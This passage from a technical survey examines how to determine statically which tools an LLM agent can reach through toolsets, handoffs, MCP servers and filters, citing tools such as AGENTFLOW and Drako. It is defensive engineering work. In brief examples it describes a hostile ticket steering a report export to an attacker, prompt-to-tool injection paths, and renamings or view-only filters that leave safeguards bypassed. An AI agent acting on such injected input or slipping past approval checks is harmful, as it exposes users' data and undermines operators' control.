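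Helm and colleagues criticize using tests as the standard of comparison. A unit test can call a function that no normal run would reach, and an analysis that correctly leaves it out is then penalized. The equivalent for an agent would be a test that runs the handler of `run_sql` directly and so adds an unreachable tool to the log. Helm and colleagues instead ran four Java programs from fixed entry points, using inputs from public collections, inputs they had written to reach unused code, and inputs from a *fuzzer*, a program that mutates existing inputs in search of new behavior.

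They then compared eight implementations of three standard algorithms. On Batik, a graphics toolkit, OPAL's class-hierarchy analysis produced 5 million edges and found 93.1% of the calls that occurred, but fewer than 1% of its edges appeared in any run. A more selective algorithm, which tracks the objects that can arrive at each call, produced about 129,000 edges. At least 21.6% of them were real, but it found only 58.2% of the calls that occurred. The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. On Axion, a database, three versions of the selective algorithm found 44%, 61% and 91% of the calls.

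The same paper works out what recorded runs can prove about recall. Suppose that the runs cover a share $c$ of all the calls that are really possible, and that a static graph contains a share $r$ of the recorded ones. The graph then has at least $rc$ of the possible calls and lacks at least $(1-r)c$ of them, so

$$rc \;\le\; \text{true recall} \;\le\; 1-(1-r)c.$$

The distance between the two limits is $1-c$, which shrinks as the runs cover more. The same limits apply to tools. The recorded session of the support program covered two of the eight reachable tools, so $c$ is 0.25. The third estimate, which includes the server's start-up list, contains both of those tools, so $r$ is 1. A tester who compared this estimate with the session would report perfect recall, but by the formula true recall could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. In practice the tester wouldn't know $c$ either.

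Recorded runs are more useful as input to the analysis. *Heaps Don't Lie* (2019) describes a method that gives a static analysis snapshots of a running program's memory. With snapshots from a run on a small input, the analysis found almost all the calls in a run on a larger input, without using any data from that larger run. An earlier technique, which also used information from the small run, missed more than 20% of them. Adding the server's start-up list to the support program's static graph is a modest version of this idea, and it raised recall from 0.50 to 0.75.

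### Soundiness

By 2015, specialists knew that practical tools were not sound. That year, Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in Communications of the ACM, that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't deliberately make unsound choices. Typical tools over-approximate most of a language but treat a few features, such as reflection and `eval`, as having no effect when the analysis can't work out the string involved. The manifesto calls such analyses *soundy*.

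The argument for accepting unsound tools is practical. A sound analysis would have to assume that `eval` can do anything, which would fill the graph with false edges and make the analysis too slow to finish. Many users also get good results from unsound tools, since code completion and bug finding don't require knowing every possible call. In return, Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to say which features their tools ignore and to measure how much that matters. They see little value in claiming that a tool is sound except for some feature if nearly every real program uses that feature.

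Some fields don't accept this trade-off. Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* quotes DO-333, an aircraft software standard that counts an analysis as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never asserts that a property holds when it doesn't. "This agent cannot delete contacts" is such an assertion, and a soundy analysis can get it wrong.

The manifesto also lists security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable for a vulnerability scanner, because each vulnerability it finds is useful even if it misses others. It is much less reasonable for deciding what to permit an agent to do, because a tool missing from the list is more likely to have no approval rule, and an attacker doesn't choose tools at random.

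Disclosure hasn't worked very well either. Eleven years after the manifesto, Rafieian and colleagues write that call-graph tools still rarely reveal where their results are incomplete. Documentation may give an overall score, such as the 6 out of 16 reflection tests that OPAL passed in an earlier study, but users can't tell from that score where the results for a particular program are incomplete. Their own system, CGRizz, uses language-model agents to trace missed calls to the responsible lines of an analysis tool, then inserts warnings there. They applied it to three Java tools, with 1,459 missed calls. In programs that CGRizz had not seen before, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the unsoundness. A coding agent also used the reports to rewrite programs so that the tools could follow them, and succeeded in 30 of 47 cases.

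For agent tools, the manifesto's compromise is sensible if the analysis adds an unknown node wherever it can't resolve something. A Java program may contain thousands of unresolved calls, too many to mark without overwhelming the reader, but the support program has only one unresolved server. Developers can also do by hand what the coding agent did, for instance by replacing a function that assembles a toolset with a written list.

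### From functions to tools

Most of the vocabulary carries over to agents.

| In a call graph | In an agent program |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The agent that starts the run |
| Edge | An attached tool or a handoff |
| Branch that the analysis can't decide | The supervisor check on `issue_refund` |
| Dynamic dispatch | A toolset that a function chooses during the run |
| Reflection with an unknown string | The MCP client that forwards any name to `crm` |
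| Code that the program loads later | `merge_contacts` |

The analogy is weakest where the model chooses a tool. In an ordinary program, other code determines the value of `notify`, so a sound graph may list five candidates when only one ever occurs, and the other four are false edges. No other code determines the model's choice, and $R$ by definition allows any output, so every callable tool is a real possibility and listing them all adds no false entries. As with reflection, nobody knows in advance which string a table-based dispatcher will look up, but the dispatcher can run every handler in the table and nothing else.

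An ordinary call graph also doesn't quite match the set of tools an agent can reach. For the support program, it would include `export_report`, which is triggered but not reachable. It might leave out `search_orders` because no direct call connects Triage to it, as in the example from Wang and colleagues. A standard tool could therefore both over-attribute and under-attribute on one small program. Wang and colleagues built AGENTFLOW to follow these indirect connections and also audited its errors.

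Missing source code is also a bigger problem for agents. A Java developer can usually get the libraries a program uses, but an MCP server's code may sit on another company's machine and change after the analysis. When a function's source is missing, PyCG adds an edge to that function but none from it. If an agent analysis treated `crm` that way, the server would appear to call nothing else.

Barke and Murali add that conditions without a fixed meaning are hard to analyze. Suppose the harness asked a second model whether a refund was "routine" before running `issue_refund`. The code wouldn't show when that check would pass, so a sound analysis would have to assume that it can. They also point out that one run can yield different event logs, and that monitors reading those logs may give different results on whether the agent broke a rule. Recall measured from logs can likewise depend on which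 log is used.

### A test with planted faults

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, tested reachability analysis on a trading application with an AI component. The application's safety document listed things the component must never do, such as place an order. An existing test enforced these rules by searching the component's main file for forbidden strings. One of those strings, `place_order`, appeared nowhere in the application. The functions that placed orders and made sales were `_place` and `sell_qty`, and the test didn't search for either name.

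Takashita replaced the search with a checker that builds a call graph. A developer writes a map that groups dangerous functions into capabilities and states which capabilities each entry point may have. The checker reports any entry point that can reach a capability the map doesn't allow. If it can't tell what kind of object a call involves, it deliberately over-approximates by matching the function's name alone.

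To compare the two methods, Takashita planted eight faults in a copy of the application, one at a time. The checker caught all eight and the string search caught two. The faults the search missed included a call through a helper function in another file, a direct write to the file that records the application's simulated trades, and a direct call to the order function, whose name was not on the search's list. Neither method reported a fault in the unmodified copy.

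The checker produced false alarms while Takashita was writing the map. An early version included a rule that the AI component may not change settings, and four of the five entry points failed because the component saved its own activity log with the same function that saves settings. Takashita fixed this by distinguishing calls according to the file they write to.

The same person wrote the checker, the application and the faults, and so knew what the checker could detect when choosing which faults to plant. Takashita acknowledges that nobody else has yet tried to break the argument.

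The checker did worse on a second program, a note-taking application also by Takashita, which makes 38 functions available to its user interface. The unchanged checker reported that three of these functions could reach a dangerous capability, but 11 could. If all three were correct, recall was 27%. The checker followed only one of the two ways the interface sends messages to the main program, and it did not recognize library names that began with the optional prefix `node:`. The trading application used neither the other message route nor the prefix, so neither problem had affected the checker's perfect score there.

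Takashita repaired both faults in an afternoon, and all 11 functions turned out to have their capabilities by design. The count of 11 comes from the repaired checker, so it could still be too low if there is a third blind spot. The checker reports how many calls it couldn't resolve. In the Python part of the trading application, this was 3,243, or about 70% of the total. Takashita found that nearly all of them were harmless built-in operations, such as taking the length of a list, and only three were real gaps.

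## Reading directly attached tools and handoffs from source code

If a developer attaches a tool in the code that constructs an agent, an analyst can often find the link between them without running the program. How reliably this works depends on whether the analysis only compares names or also works out which objects they refer to.

Suppose the support program's developers rewrite it for OpenAI's SDK. They attach the refund tools to Refunds directly, and they replace the check for supervisors with a rule that a person must approve every refund. Leaving out the `crm` server, the relevant code is:

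```python
@function_tool(needs_approval=True)
def issue_refund(order_id: str) -> str: ...

refund_tools = [send_email, issue_refund]

refunds = Agent(name="Refunds", tools=refund_tools)
triage = Agent(name="Triage",
               tools=[search_orders, read_ticket],
               handoffs=[refunds])
```

The line above `issue_refund` is a *decorator*, which here marks the function as a tool. The other tools have the same decorator without the approval setting. `run_sql` is still in the code, but no agent has it.

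### Matching names in a tools list

The documentation of Drako, a program that scans agent code for security problems, describes the simplest method. Drako parses the source into an *abstract syntax tree*, which represents the code's grammatical structure but not the values its variables will hold. It extracts the `tools=` argument of each agent and each task, since CrewAI developers can give tools to either. It then checks whether each tool appears in these lists and assigns it one of three labels.

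| Label | Criterion |
|---|---|
| REACHABLE | The tool is in at least one agent's `tools=` list |
| POTENTIALLY_REACHABLE | The tool's name appears near an agent definition, but not in an explicit `tools=` list |
| UNREACHABLE | No agent or task refers to the tool |

Drako's list of supported frameworks doesn't include OpenAI's SDK, but the criteria are easy to apply by hand. They correctly classify `search_orders` and `read_ticket` as REACHABLE and `run_sql` as UNREACHABLE. `send_email` and `issue_refund` are only POTENTIALLY_REACHABLE, because the `tools=` argument of Refunds contains the variable `refund_tools`, an *alias* (a second name for an object), instead of the tools' own names. If the developers moved the list to another file and imported it, neither tool's name would appear near an agent, and the criteria would classify both tools as UNREACHABLE.

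A loop can remove the names altogether. In this version, `actions` is a module that contains the two functions:

```python
refund_tools = []
for f in vars(actions).values():
    if is_tool(f):
        refund_tools.append(f)
```

Drako states that it may not fully capture lists that a program assembles while running, and that it labels the tools in them POTENTIALLY_REACHABLE. The loop here mentions no tools by name, so if Drako relied on comparing names, it would have to give that label to every tool in the project. An UNREACHABLE label is therefore best read as meaning that Drako found no matching name.

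Name matching can also label a tool REACHABLE when no run gets to the agent that has it. In the terms defined earlier, the label shows only that the tool is attached. If the developers deleted the handoff to Refunds but left the agent in the file with its tools listed by name, those tools would still be labelled REACHABLE. Drako calls findings with this label "actively exploitable", but a match in a list is far from enough to establish that.

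Framework coverage also varies. Drako's package page, *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform*, says the scanner parses CrewAI, LangGraph, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel code but detects Pydantic AI and LangChain only by their import statements. Its reachability documentation, however, describes how the scanner extracts tools for both. Anyone using either framework should first try the scanner on a small program with known links.

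Reading only configuration files is riskier still. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) describes a checker for agent configurations and tests it on 835 of them from GitHub. Liu examined 50 of the reported errors in projects that didn't use CrewAI and found that 23 were false, because Python code or an environment variable supplied the field that seemed to be missing. When the checker also read the Python code, 22 of the 23 disappeared. Most of these errors concerned prompts, models and step limits, so 23 in 50 doesn't measure how often tools are misattributed.

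The results for CrewAI are more relevant because its developers define tools in Python. Reading the code as well raised the share of correct findings from 5% to 100%. One real CrewAI file in the paper describes a research analyst with `tools: []`. Liu's translator, working from the file alone, turns this into a model call with no tools, but the Python code may still attach some.

### From source code to facts

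AGENTFLOW (Wang et al., July 2026) handles the alias in the support program by tracing each name back to the object it stands for. It first recognizes *constructs*, pieces of code that have a special meaning in a framework, such as `@function_tool` or `Agent(...)`. Its registry contains 143 constructs: 48 for OpenAI's SDK, 31 for Semantic Kernel, 27 for LangChain and LangGraph together, 22 for LlamaIndex and 15 for CrewAI.

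The numbers are this large partly because frameworks offer several ways to write the same thing. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a `handoffs=` list may contain either an agent or the result of calling `handoff()` on one. An analysis that recognized only `handoff()` calls would miss the link from Triage to Refunds.

AGENTFLOW then resolves aliases with the help of YASA, an existing program analyzer. In the support program, this means tracing `refund_tools` to the list on the line above and each item in the list to its function. Finally, AGENTFLOW writes what it has found as short *facts* with the same format for every framework. Worked out by hand, the main ones for the support program are:

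```
BindTool  Triage          search_orders
BindTool  Triage          read_ticket
BindTool  Refunds         send_email
BindTool  Refunds         issue_refund
Transfer  Triage          Refunds
BranchIf  RefundApproval  issue_refund
```

A `BindTool` fact means that an agent has a tool, a `Transfer` fact means that one agent can hand off to another, and a `BranchIf` fact means that a condition protects a tool. Each `BindTool` fact comes with a matching `Call` fact, which means that the agent may invoke the tool. `run_sql` has a fact recording that it exists, but no `BindTool` fact.

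### Following control edges from Triage

AGENTFLOW builds three graphs from these facts. The *component graph* shows which parts belong together, the *control graph* shows where execution can go next, and the *data graph* shows where information can flow. Reachability depends on the control graph:

```
Triage  --> search_orders
Triage  --> read_ticket
Triage  --> Refunds
Refunds --> send_email
Refunds --> RefundApproval --> issue_refund
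```

Let $a_0$ be the agent that starts the run, and write $a_0 \leadsto t$ if the control graph contains a path from $a_0$ to tool $t$. The static estimate of the reachable set is then

$$S(a_0) = \{\, t : a_0 \leadsto t \,\}.$$

$S$ contains all four tools in the graph if we start from Triage, but only `send_email` and `issue_refund` if we start from Refunds, because there is no handoff back. With `crm` restored, the estimate also needs an unknown node for the server's tools.

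The component graph can't replace the control graph here, because the component graph's edges have no direction. Wang and colleagues define an agent's inventory as everything connected to it by one or more edges in the component graph. Taken literally, this puts `search_orders` in the inventory of Refunds, because Refunds connects to Triage and Triage connects to the tool. The inventory helps with finding related parts, but someone writing permissions for Refunds should follow the arrows in the control graph.

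The approval rule doesn't remove `issue_refund`, so the tool stays in $S$ with a note that someone has to approve the call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a tool's approval setting still applies after a handoff.

Other protections may not apply after a handoff. OpenAI's *input guardrails*, which are automatic checks on incoming messages, run only for the first agent in a chain. If a developer put one on Refunds to block suspicious requests, it would not run in conversations that started with Triage. To draw guards correctly, an analysis has to account for each framework's rules, because a rule like this doesn't appear in the line of code that constructs Refunds.

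OpenAI presents a handoff to the model as a tool with a name like `transfer_to_refunds`, so an analyst who treats it as an ordinary tool will miss both of the receiving agent's tools. The handoff's `is_enabled` setting can be a function that decides during the run whether the handoff is available. The analysis should keep the edge unless it can show that this function always returns false. A developer can also supply an `on_handoff` function, which runs when the model requests the handoff. If that function writes to a database, the model can cause the write without calling anything in a `tools=` list.

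The data graph matters for AGENTFLOW's security reports, which are the only part of its output with a published error rate. Let $p$ be a prompt, $a$ an agent and $c$ a tool that AGENTFLOW classes as sensitive. It reports the three together if

$$p \leadsto_{\text{data}} a, \qquad a \leadsto_{\text{control}} c \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a, c) \in E_{\text{arg}}.$$

The conditions mean that the prompt can influence the agent, the agent can reach the tool, and information from the agent can enter the tool's arguments. For example, a customer's message to Triage might pass to Refunds with the handoff and end up in the body of an email.

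### Comparing the number of recovered tools

Wang and colleagues compared AGENTFLOW with two open-source programs that read syntax trees. Agentic Radar draws an agent program's workflow and lists its tools and MCP servers. Repello's Agent Wiz has a separate parser for each of ten frameworks and extracts tools, calls and transitions between agents. They sampled 60 projects of different sizes, 20 for each of the three framework families that all the programs support.

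| Program | Projects analyzed | Agents | Capabilities | Capabilities per analyzed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTFLOW | 59 | 738 | 314 | 5.3 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 54 | 1.7 |
| Agent Wiz | 60 | 284 | 35 | 0.6 |

Agentic Radar failed on 29 projects and AGENTFLOW ran out of time on one. The last column divides the published totals by the number of projects each program could analyze, and it shows that these failures explain only part of the gap. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because the projects Agentic Radar could analyze may differ from the rest.

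These counts don't measure recall, because nobody established how many capabilities the 60 projects contain. AGENTFLOW could have found 314 out of 320 or 314 out of 1,000. Some of the 314 could also be false, in which case a program with a lower count might be more precise. Two of the paper's authors inspected AGENTFLOW's graphs for false and missing items, but the paper gives no error rates from that inspection.

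"Capabilities" also aren't quite the same as tools, because they include whole MCP servers and *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. In the paper's example, a server labelled `send_email` counts as one capability, though a server can offer any number of tools.

The totals also depend on counting rules. AGENTFLOW found 599 prompts in these 60 projects, but only 434 in another experiment that covered the same 60 projects and 40 more. The two experiments must have counted prompts differently, so small differences between such totals mean little. The difference between 314 and 54 is probably too large for counting rules to explain, and is good evidence that AGENTFLOW recovers many items that the simpler programs miss.

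### An audit of the security reports

The audit comes closer to measuring errors. Wang and colleagues ran AGENTFLOW on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, and it reported 4,357 prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them. Two of the researchers then read the source code behind 100 of these reports and confirmed 73.

Of the 27 false positives, 25 had a valid path from the prompt to the tool, but AGENTFLOW misclassified the *sink*, the operation at the end of the path. Thirteen of these sinks read local files or allowed access to files outside the intended directory, but didn't write or delete anything. Seven ran database queries that couldn't change data, and five were restricted calculators that AGENTFLOW classified as tools that run arbitrary code.

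For tool attribution, those 25 count as successes. If the confirmed reports also had valid paths, as they should, then at least 98 of the 100 reports linked an agent to a tool it could reach, which is much better than the headline precision of 73% suggests. But this result covers only sensitive tools that a prompt can influence, and the paths were judged by reading code rather than by making the calls. The links in these reports may also be easier to recover than the rest, since AGENTFLOW had to reconstruct a whole path for each report.

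The paper also describes a check of 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AGENTFLOW had not reported as risky. Nine of them were risky. AGENTFLOW's recall, the share of risky agents it reports, depends on how many such agents went unreported, so it can't be taken to be 91%. Suppose an analyzer correctly reports 73 risky agents and doesn't report 100 others, nine of them risky. It has found 73 of 82, or 89%. If it doesn't report 1,000 others and 9% of them are risky, it has found 73 of 163, or 45%. The paper doesn't give the number of unreported agents with privileged tools.

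Some of the nine misses involved dynamically bound tools, custom code for coordinating agents, or state and tool bindings specific to LangGraph. In these cases AGENTFLOW may well have failed to connect an agent to its tool. Others involved custom wrappers around system commands. There AGENTFLOW may have found the tool but not recognized that it ran commands, which would be a mistake about the tool's effects rather than a missed link. The paper doesn't give the number of misses for each cause, so the rate of missed links could be well below nine in 100.

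It could also be higher. The paper doesn't explain how the agents with privileged tools were identified. If they were found using AGENTFLOW's own graphs, the sample would exclude any agent whose privileged tools AGENTFLOW had missed entirely. The audit is therefore good evidence that the links behind AGENTFLOW's reports are seldom false, but weak evidence about how many links it misses.

AGENTFLOW is also limited to Python and, according to the paper, is less effective when developers build agents without recognizable framework constructs. Its registry needs updating whenever a framework changes. It takes a median of 14 seconds per project, so a developer could run it on every change to the code. That would be a reasonable way to catch newly attached tools, but it would not establish that an agent lacks a tool, because the analysis isn't sound.

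### Bills of materials with and without links

Several programs produce agent bills of materials, but many of these inventories don't show which agent has which tool. The sample output in Drako's *Agent BOM* lists three agents (a researcher, a writer and a reviewer) and twelve tools, one of which runs code. It doesn't show which agent can run code, even though Drako's reachability feature has to match agents with tools to assign its labels.

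Wang and colleagues compared AGENTFLOW's inventories with those of Drako, Trusera's AI-BOM and Cisco's AI BOM on 100 projects.

| Program | Entries | Agents | Capabilities | Links between agents and capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTFLOW | 2,295 | 784 | 565 | 403 |
| Drako | 971 | 141 | 194 | none |
| Trusera's AI-BOM | 3,615 | none | none | none |
| Cisco's AI BOM | 141 | 17 | 4 | none |

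Trusera's program produced the longest lists, but they consist mostly of models and software packages. They could help someone check whether a project depends on a vulnerable package, but not decide what an agent may do.

AGENTFLOW found 403 links between 784 agents and 565 capabilities. Each link joins one agent to one capability, so at least 381 agents and 162 capabilities have no link. Some of these will really be unconnected, since projects contain leftovers like `run_sql` and some agents only write text. AGENTFLOW may have missed links for others, and the counts don't distinguish the two cases. A reviewer should check unlinked tools before dismissing them, starting with those that can do the most damage.

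Proposed inventories cover more than the existing programs record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding model weights, system prompts and MCP servers to the usual list of software packages. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes an inventory of the deployed configuration, including tools, approvals, credentials and the data an agent can reach. A team could sign this inventory, attach it to a release and compare it with the previous version. The comparison would be especially useful for finding new links between agents and tools. If a developer added `issue_refund` to Triage's list, an inventory that lists only the support program's agents and tools would not change, because it would already include both.

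An inventory that links agents to tools can also serve as a permission list. Drako generates a configuration that ties each agent to the tools the scan found. At first it only records violations, but the developer can later set it to block them. If every call passes through this check, a tool that the scan missed then stops working for that agent. Someone is likely to notice the under-attribution, and the missed tool isn't left unguarded.

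### Newer analyzers

None of the more recent programs has a measured recall for links between agents and tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-SCAN, which comes from the same group as AGENTFLOW and looks for agents that could keep calling models or tools without limit. It covers eight frameworks and represents tool dispatch and handoffs in a common format. To resolve names, it follows imports, local assignments, object fields and the results of functions that construct objects, but it doesn't trace objects through the whole program. Hou, Wang and colleagues confirmed 68 of its 74 findings in 6,549 repositories, but those findings concern endless loops, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately IAL-SCAN identifies an agent's tools.

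AGENTSECGRAPH, the program described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), works in the opposite direction, starting with operations such as running a command or deleting a file and looking backward for input from an agent. In 67 repositories, it found 23,866 such operations. It found evidence that outside input might influence 9,821 of them (41%), but evidence tied to a specific agent framework, such as a decorator that marks a tool, for only 749 (3.1%).

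The figure may be low because most of these operations are in ordinary code that no agent can run, or because the program fails to recognize how agents reach them. It isn't possible to tell which from the study, and Cui warns against treating the rates as estimates of recall. The program also lacks a complete alias analysis, so it could fail on a list like `refund_tools`. Cui says that a graph is not a proof of reachability and gives its edges cautious names such as `may_guard`. This is sensible, because a reader who sees only the graph can still tell how strong the evidence is.

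*AgentLens* (2026) argues more generally that static analysis can't show whether a model, whose planning is unpredictable, can reach a vulnerable tool, or whether permission checks would block the call. As an example, it reports that *Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner for Python agent code and MCP configuration files, found no vulnerabilities in the agent-building platform Langflow that held up when tested.

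The point about planning doesn't affect $R$, because $R$ allows any model output. The point about permission checks is stronger, because an analyzer can read `needs_approval=True` from the source but often can't predict what a function that checks the user's account will return. It then has to keep the tool in its estimate and record the condition, which someone has to test in the deployed program.

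## Tools supplied through toolsets and workflows

A toolset can leave an analyst unsure about a whole group of tools, rather than the single tool affected by a permission check, because code may merge, filter, rename or replace the group before the model receives any definitions. The analyst can usually still find an upper limit on the tools the model could receive by working out what each operation can add or remove.

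### Safe bounds for toolset operations

For a toolset $T$, let $B(T)$ be a set of handlers that includes every handler $T$ could supply in any permitted run. If a developer lists the tools explicitly, $B(T)$ is that list. The table gives a safe bound for each of the main operations Pydantic documents.

| Operation | Safe bound |
|---|---|
| Combine $T_1$ and $T_2$ | $B(T_1) \cup B(T_2)$ |
| Filter $T$ | $B(T)$, minus any tool that the condition always excludes |
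| Rename or prefix the tools in $T$ | $B(T)$, under new names |
| Build a toolset with a function | The union of the bounds of every toolset the function may return |
| Pass $T_2$ to a run of an agent that has $T_1$ | $B(T_1) \cup B(T_2)$ |
| Override $T_1$ with $T_2$ | $B(T_2)$ inside the override, $B(T_1)$ elsewhere |
| Register tools during a run | $B(T)$ plus the handlers from every registration site, or an unknown node |

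Pydantic AI runs a filter before each step and gives it the state of the run and each tool's definition. One filter in the documentation drops every tool with "fahrenheit" in its name, which reduces four tools to three. An analyst can apply this filter by hand because the result depends only on the tools' names. In an example from Pydantic's *Advanced Tool Features*, a tool is available only if a value supplied by the calling program equals 42. The agent calls the tool when the value is 42 and makes no tool calls when it is 41. An analyst who can't rule out a value of 42 has to keep the tool on the list of those the agent might call.

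LangChain's *wrap_model_call* describes a component that filters tools by asking a language model to select them before the main request is sent. $R$ allows any model output, including the selecting model's, so such a filter can't make the bound smaller.

A condition that always excludes a tool removes it from $R$ only if the dispatcher enforces the exclusion. In a copy of Pydantic AI's source code on Glama, the dispatcher looks up the requested name among the tools for the current step and answers any other name with "Unknown tool name", so a filtered tool is not callable at that step. Not every framework enforces its filters this way. A thread on LangChain's forum, *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, distinguishes the tools a model can see from the tools the program can execute. If a filter changes only what the model sees, the analyst should not change the bound,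 because a hidden tool may still work, as the Kubernetes server's deletion tool did.

LangChain also has an error message, *DYNAMIC_TOOL_ERROR_TEMPLATE*, for the reverse case, in which code adds a tool definition to the request but the agent has no handler for it. The message suggests either registering the tool when constructing the agent or executing it through *middleware*, code that runs around each call. The second fix creates a working tool that never appears in the agent's `tools=` list.

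### Why identity should follow the handler

Pydantic's examples give one clock function three names. It starts as `now`, a prefix turns it into `datetime_now`, and a renaming step turns that into `current_time`. An inventory that identifies tools by name could list this one handler as three tools. One name can also cover different behaviors, because a developer can wrap a toolset in a class that changes what a call does without changing the tool's name. An inventory should therefore record the handler, any wrappers around it, and the names each agent uses for it.

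A tool's name in a log may differ from its name in the source. According to Pydantic, a single tool's `prepare` function can change the name the model sees without changing the name under which the toolset stores the tool. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolset can add a prefix to the name of every tool from an MCP server. According to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*, ADK strips the prefix before forwarding the call, so the harness and the server may log the same call under different names.

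Renaming can also disable a safeguard. Pydantic's approval example requires consent for tools whose names start with `temperature`. It works because an earlier step renames `weather_temperature_celsius` to `temperature_celsius`. If the developer applied the approval rule before the renaming, no name would match and both temperature tools would run without consent. An analyst checking a name-based rule has to find out which names the tools have at that point in the chain.

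### Adding, replacing and registering tools

Toolsets supplied at the start of a run add to the agent's own. In Pydantic's example, an agent has one tool, `agent_tool`, and a run that also passes in `extra_tool` offers both. Inside an override, the same call offers only `override_tool`, and the library ignores the extra toolset. An analyst has to check every place where the program starts a run to find the additions.

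Of the operations in the table, an override is the most likely to lead an analyst to list too few tools. An analyst who wrongly assumes that a run takes place inside an override will omit all the tools it would have replaced. If it's unclear whether the override applies, the safe choice is to include both the original tools and their replacements. Developers often use overrides in tests, so a test may exercise different tools from the ones customers get. According to the documentation, an override replaces toolsets, but this doesn't establish that it removes tools attached directly to the agent.

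Some programs accept tool definitions from other programs. In another example from Pydantic, a web page sends the agent's program a list of tools that the page can execute, such as one that reads the browser's preferred language. When the model calls one of them, the run stops, the page executes the tool, and a new run continues with the result. The agent's source code doesn't contain the names of these tools, so the estimate needs an unknown node unless the assumptions restrict which pages may connect.

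To find tools that handlers register during a run by calling `add_function`, the analyst should start with the initial tools, add whatever their handlers register, then examine the new handlers in the same way until no new tools turn up. Registration code adds no tools if it sits in a handler that no run can start. If the name or the function comes from a variable that the analysis can't resolve, that registration site needs an unknown node.

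*Deferred loading* looks similar but is easier to handle. The developer supplies the tools at the start, but the library hides them until the model searches for them or another tool's result reveals them. The bound already includes these tools, so the analyst only has to keep them there even though early requests omit them.

### A tool that swaps one toolset for another

Pydantic's documentation includes an agent that can change its own tools. Its code, simplified, is:

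```python
@agent.toolset
def current_tools(ctx):
    if ctx.deps.active == "weather":
        return weather_toolset
    return datetime_toolset

@agent.tool
def toggle(ctx):
    ctx.deps.toggle()
```

The library calls `current_tools` before each step. The weather toolset has three tools and the date toolset has one. `toggle` is always available and switches `active` from one value to the other. In a run that starts with the weather tools and calls `toggle` once, the requests offer these names:

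| Request | Tools offered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toggle | `toggle`, `temperature_celsius`, `temperature_fahrenheit`, `conditions` | 4 |
| After the toggle | `toggle`, `now` | 2 |

The union has five names, but no request offers all five. The bounding rule for functions gives the same union without running anything, by adding the one tool attached directly, the three from one possible return value and the one from the other.

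The example in the documentation runs the agent twice and prints only the last request of each run, which contains two tool names the first time and four the second. The first list has a recall of 0.4 against the agent's full set of tools and the second has 0.8, both with perfect precision.

The second run starts with the date tools because the program passes the same `deps` object to both runs, and the first run changed it. Earlier runs can therefore be part of the environment $e$. This doesn't affect $R$ when the agent has `toggle`, since a run can reach all five tools from either starting value. If the developer removed `toggle`, a run would have either the three weather tools or `now`, and $R$ would depend on which starting values the assumptions allow. A developer can also tell the library to build the toolset only once per run, and calling `toggle` then affects only later runs.

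An older version of Pydantic's example did the same thing by replacing the toolset inside a wrapper. It had the same five tool names, but the line that created the wrapper referred only to the weather toolset. An analysis that read only the constructors would have found four tools and missed `now`.

### Allow lists and block lists

OpenAI's SDK applies its filters to MCP servers. As OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* describes, a developer can supply a list of allowed names, a list of blocked names, or both, in which case the SDK applies the allowed list first. Let $M$ be the server's tools, $A$ the allowed names and $K$ the blocked ones. The filter exposes

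$$(M \cap A) \setminus K \;\subseteq\; A \setminus K.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $M$, so an allow list limits the exposed names even if nobody knows what the server offers. A block list alone leaves $M \setminus K$, which still needs an unknown node. If the operators of `crm` added `merge_contacts`, the harness would not offer it if the support program's developers had allowed only `find_contact` and `update_contact`, but would offer it if they had blocked only `delete_contact`.

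The SDK also accepts a filter function that receives the run's state, the agent and the server's name. The example in the documentation hides tools whose names start with `danger_` from an agent called Code Reviewer. If the server's operator drops that prefix from a tool's name, the filter exposes the tool to the agent. OpenAI describes all these filters as controlling which tools the program exposes, so a developer who relies on one for security should also test whether the harness refuses calls to the tools it hides.

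### Triggered tools in workflows

Toolsets determine which tools the model can choose from, but a workflow may also run tools itself, as the support program does with `export_report`. To tell whether the model chooses a step, an analyst can hold the environment fixed and vary the model's outputs. The model chooses the step if some outputs lead to it and others avoid it, but not if the step happens in every completed run or in none. On the last day of the month, `export_report` runs whatever the model writes, and on other days it never runs, so the workflow triggers it.

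Suppose the monthly export still runs automatically, but the model writes the destination address. The tool is still triggered, because the model can't start the export, but an attacker could now use a hostile ticket to have the report sent to them. Wang and colleagues keep control flow and data flow in separate graphs, which helps here because the model influences only the data. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to a tool* recommends that the application, not the model, set values such as the user's ID. The application should set the report's destination too.

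Suppose the model ends each conversation by writing `export` or `close`, and code runs `export_report` if it wrote `export`. The harness never sends the model a definition of `export_report`, but the tool should still count as reachable because the branching code acts as a dispatcher, with `export` as the tool's name. If that branch ran `export_report` and then `send_email`, the model could reach both tools, but only in that order. The inventory should mention the order, since this access is narrower than being able to call either tool alone.

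| Version of `export_report` | Who starts the call | Who writes the address | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, to a fixed address | Workflow | Developer | Triggered |
| Monthly, to an address from the model | Workflow | Model | Triggered, with model-written arguments |
| After the model writes `export` | Model | Developer | Reachable |
| Attached to Triage as an ordinary tool | Model | Model | Reachable |

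A tool that wraps a whole agent is harder to count. Docs.rs' *adk-tool* lists one, `AgentTool`, in a Rust version of ADK. If the developers replaced the handoff to Refunds with a tool called `handle_refund`, Triage's model would get one new tool. Calling it would start Refunds, whose own model could then call `send_email` and `issue_refund`. Both stay in $R$ because they are callable at some step of the run, and `handle_refund` joins them because it has its own handler, so $R$ grows from eight tools to nine. A permission list for Triage alone should contain `handle_refund`, with a note that calling it can lead to calls to `send_email` and `issue_refund`, since Triage's model can't call those two by name.

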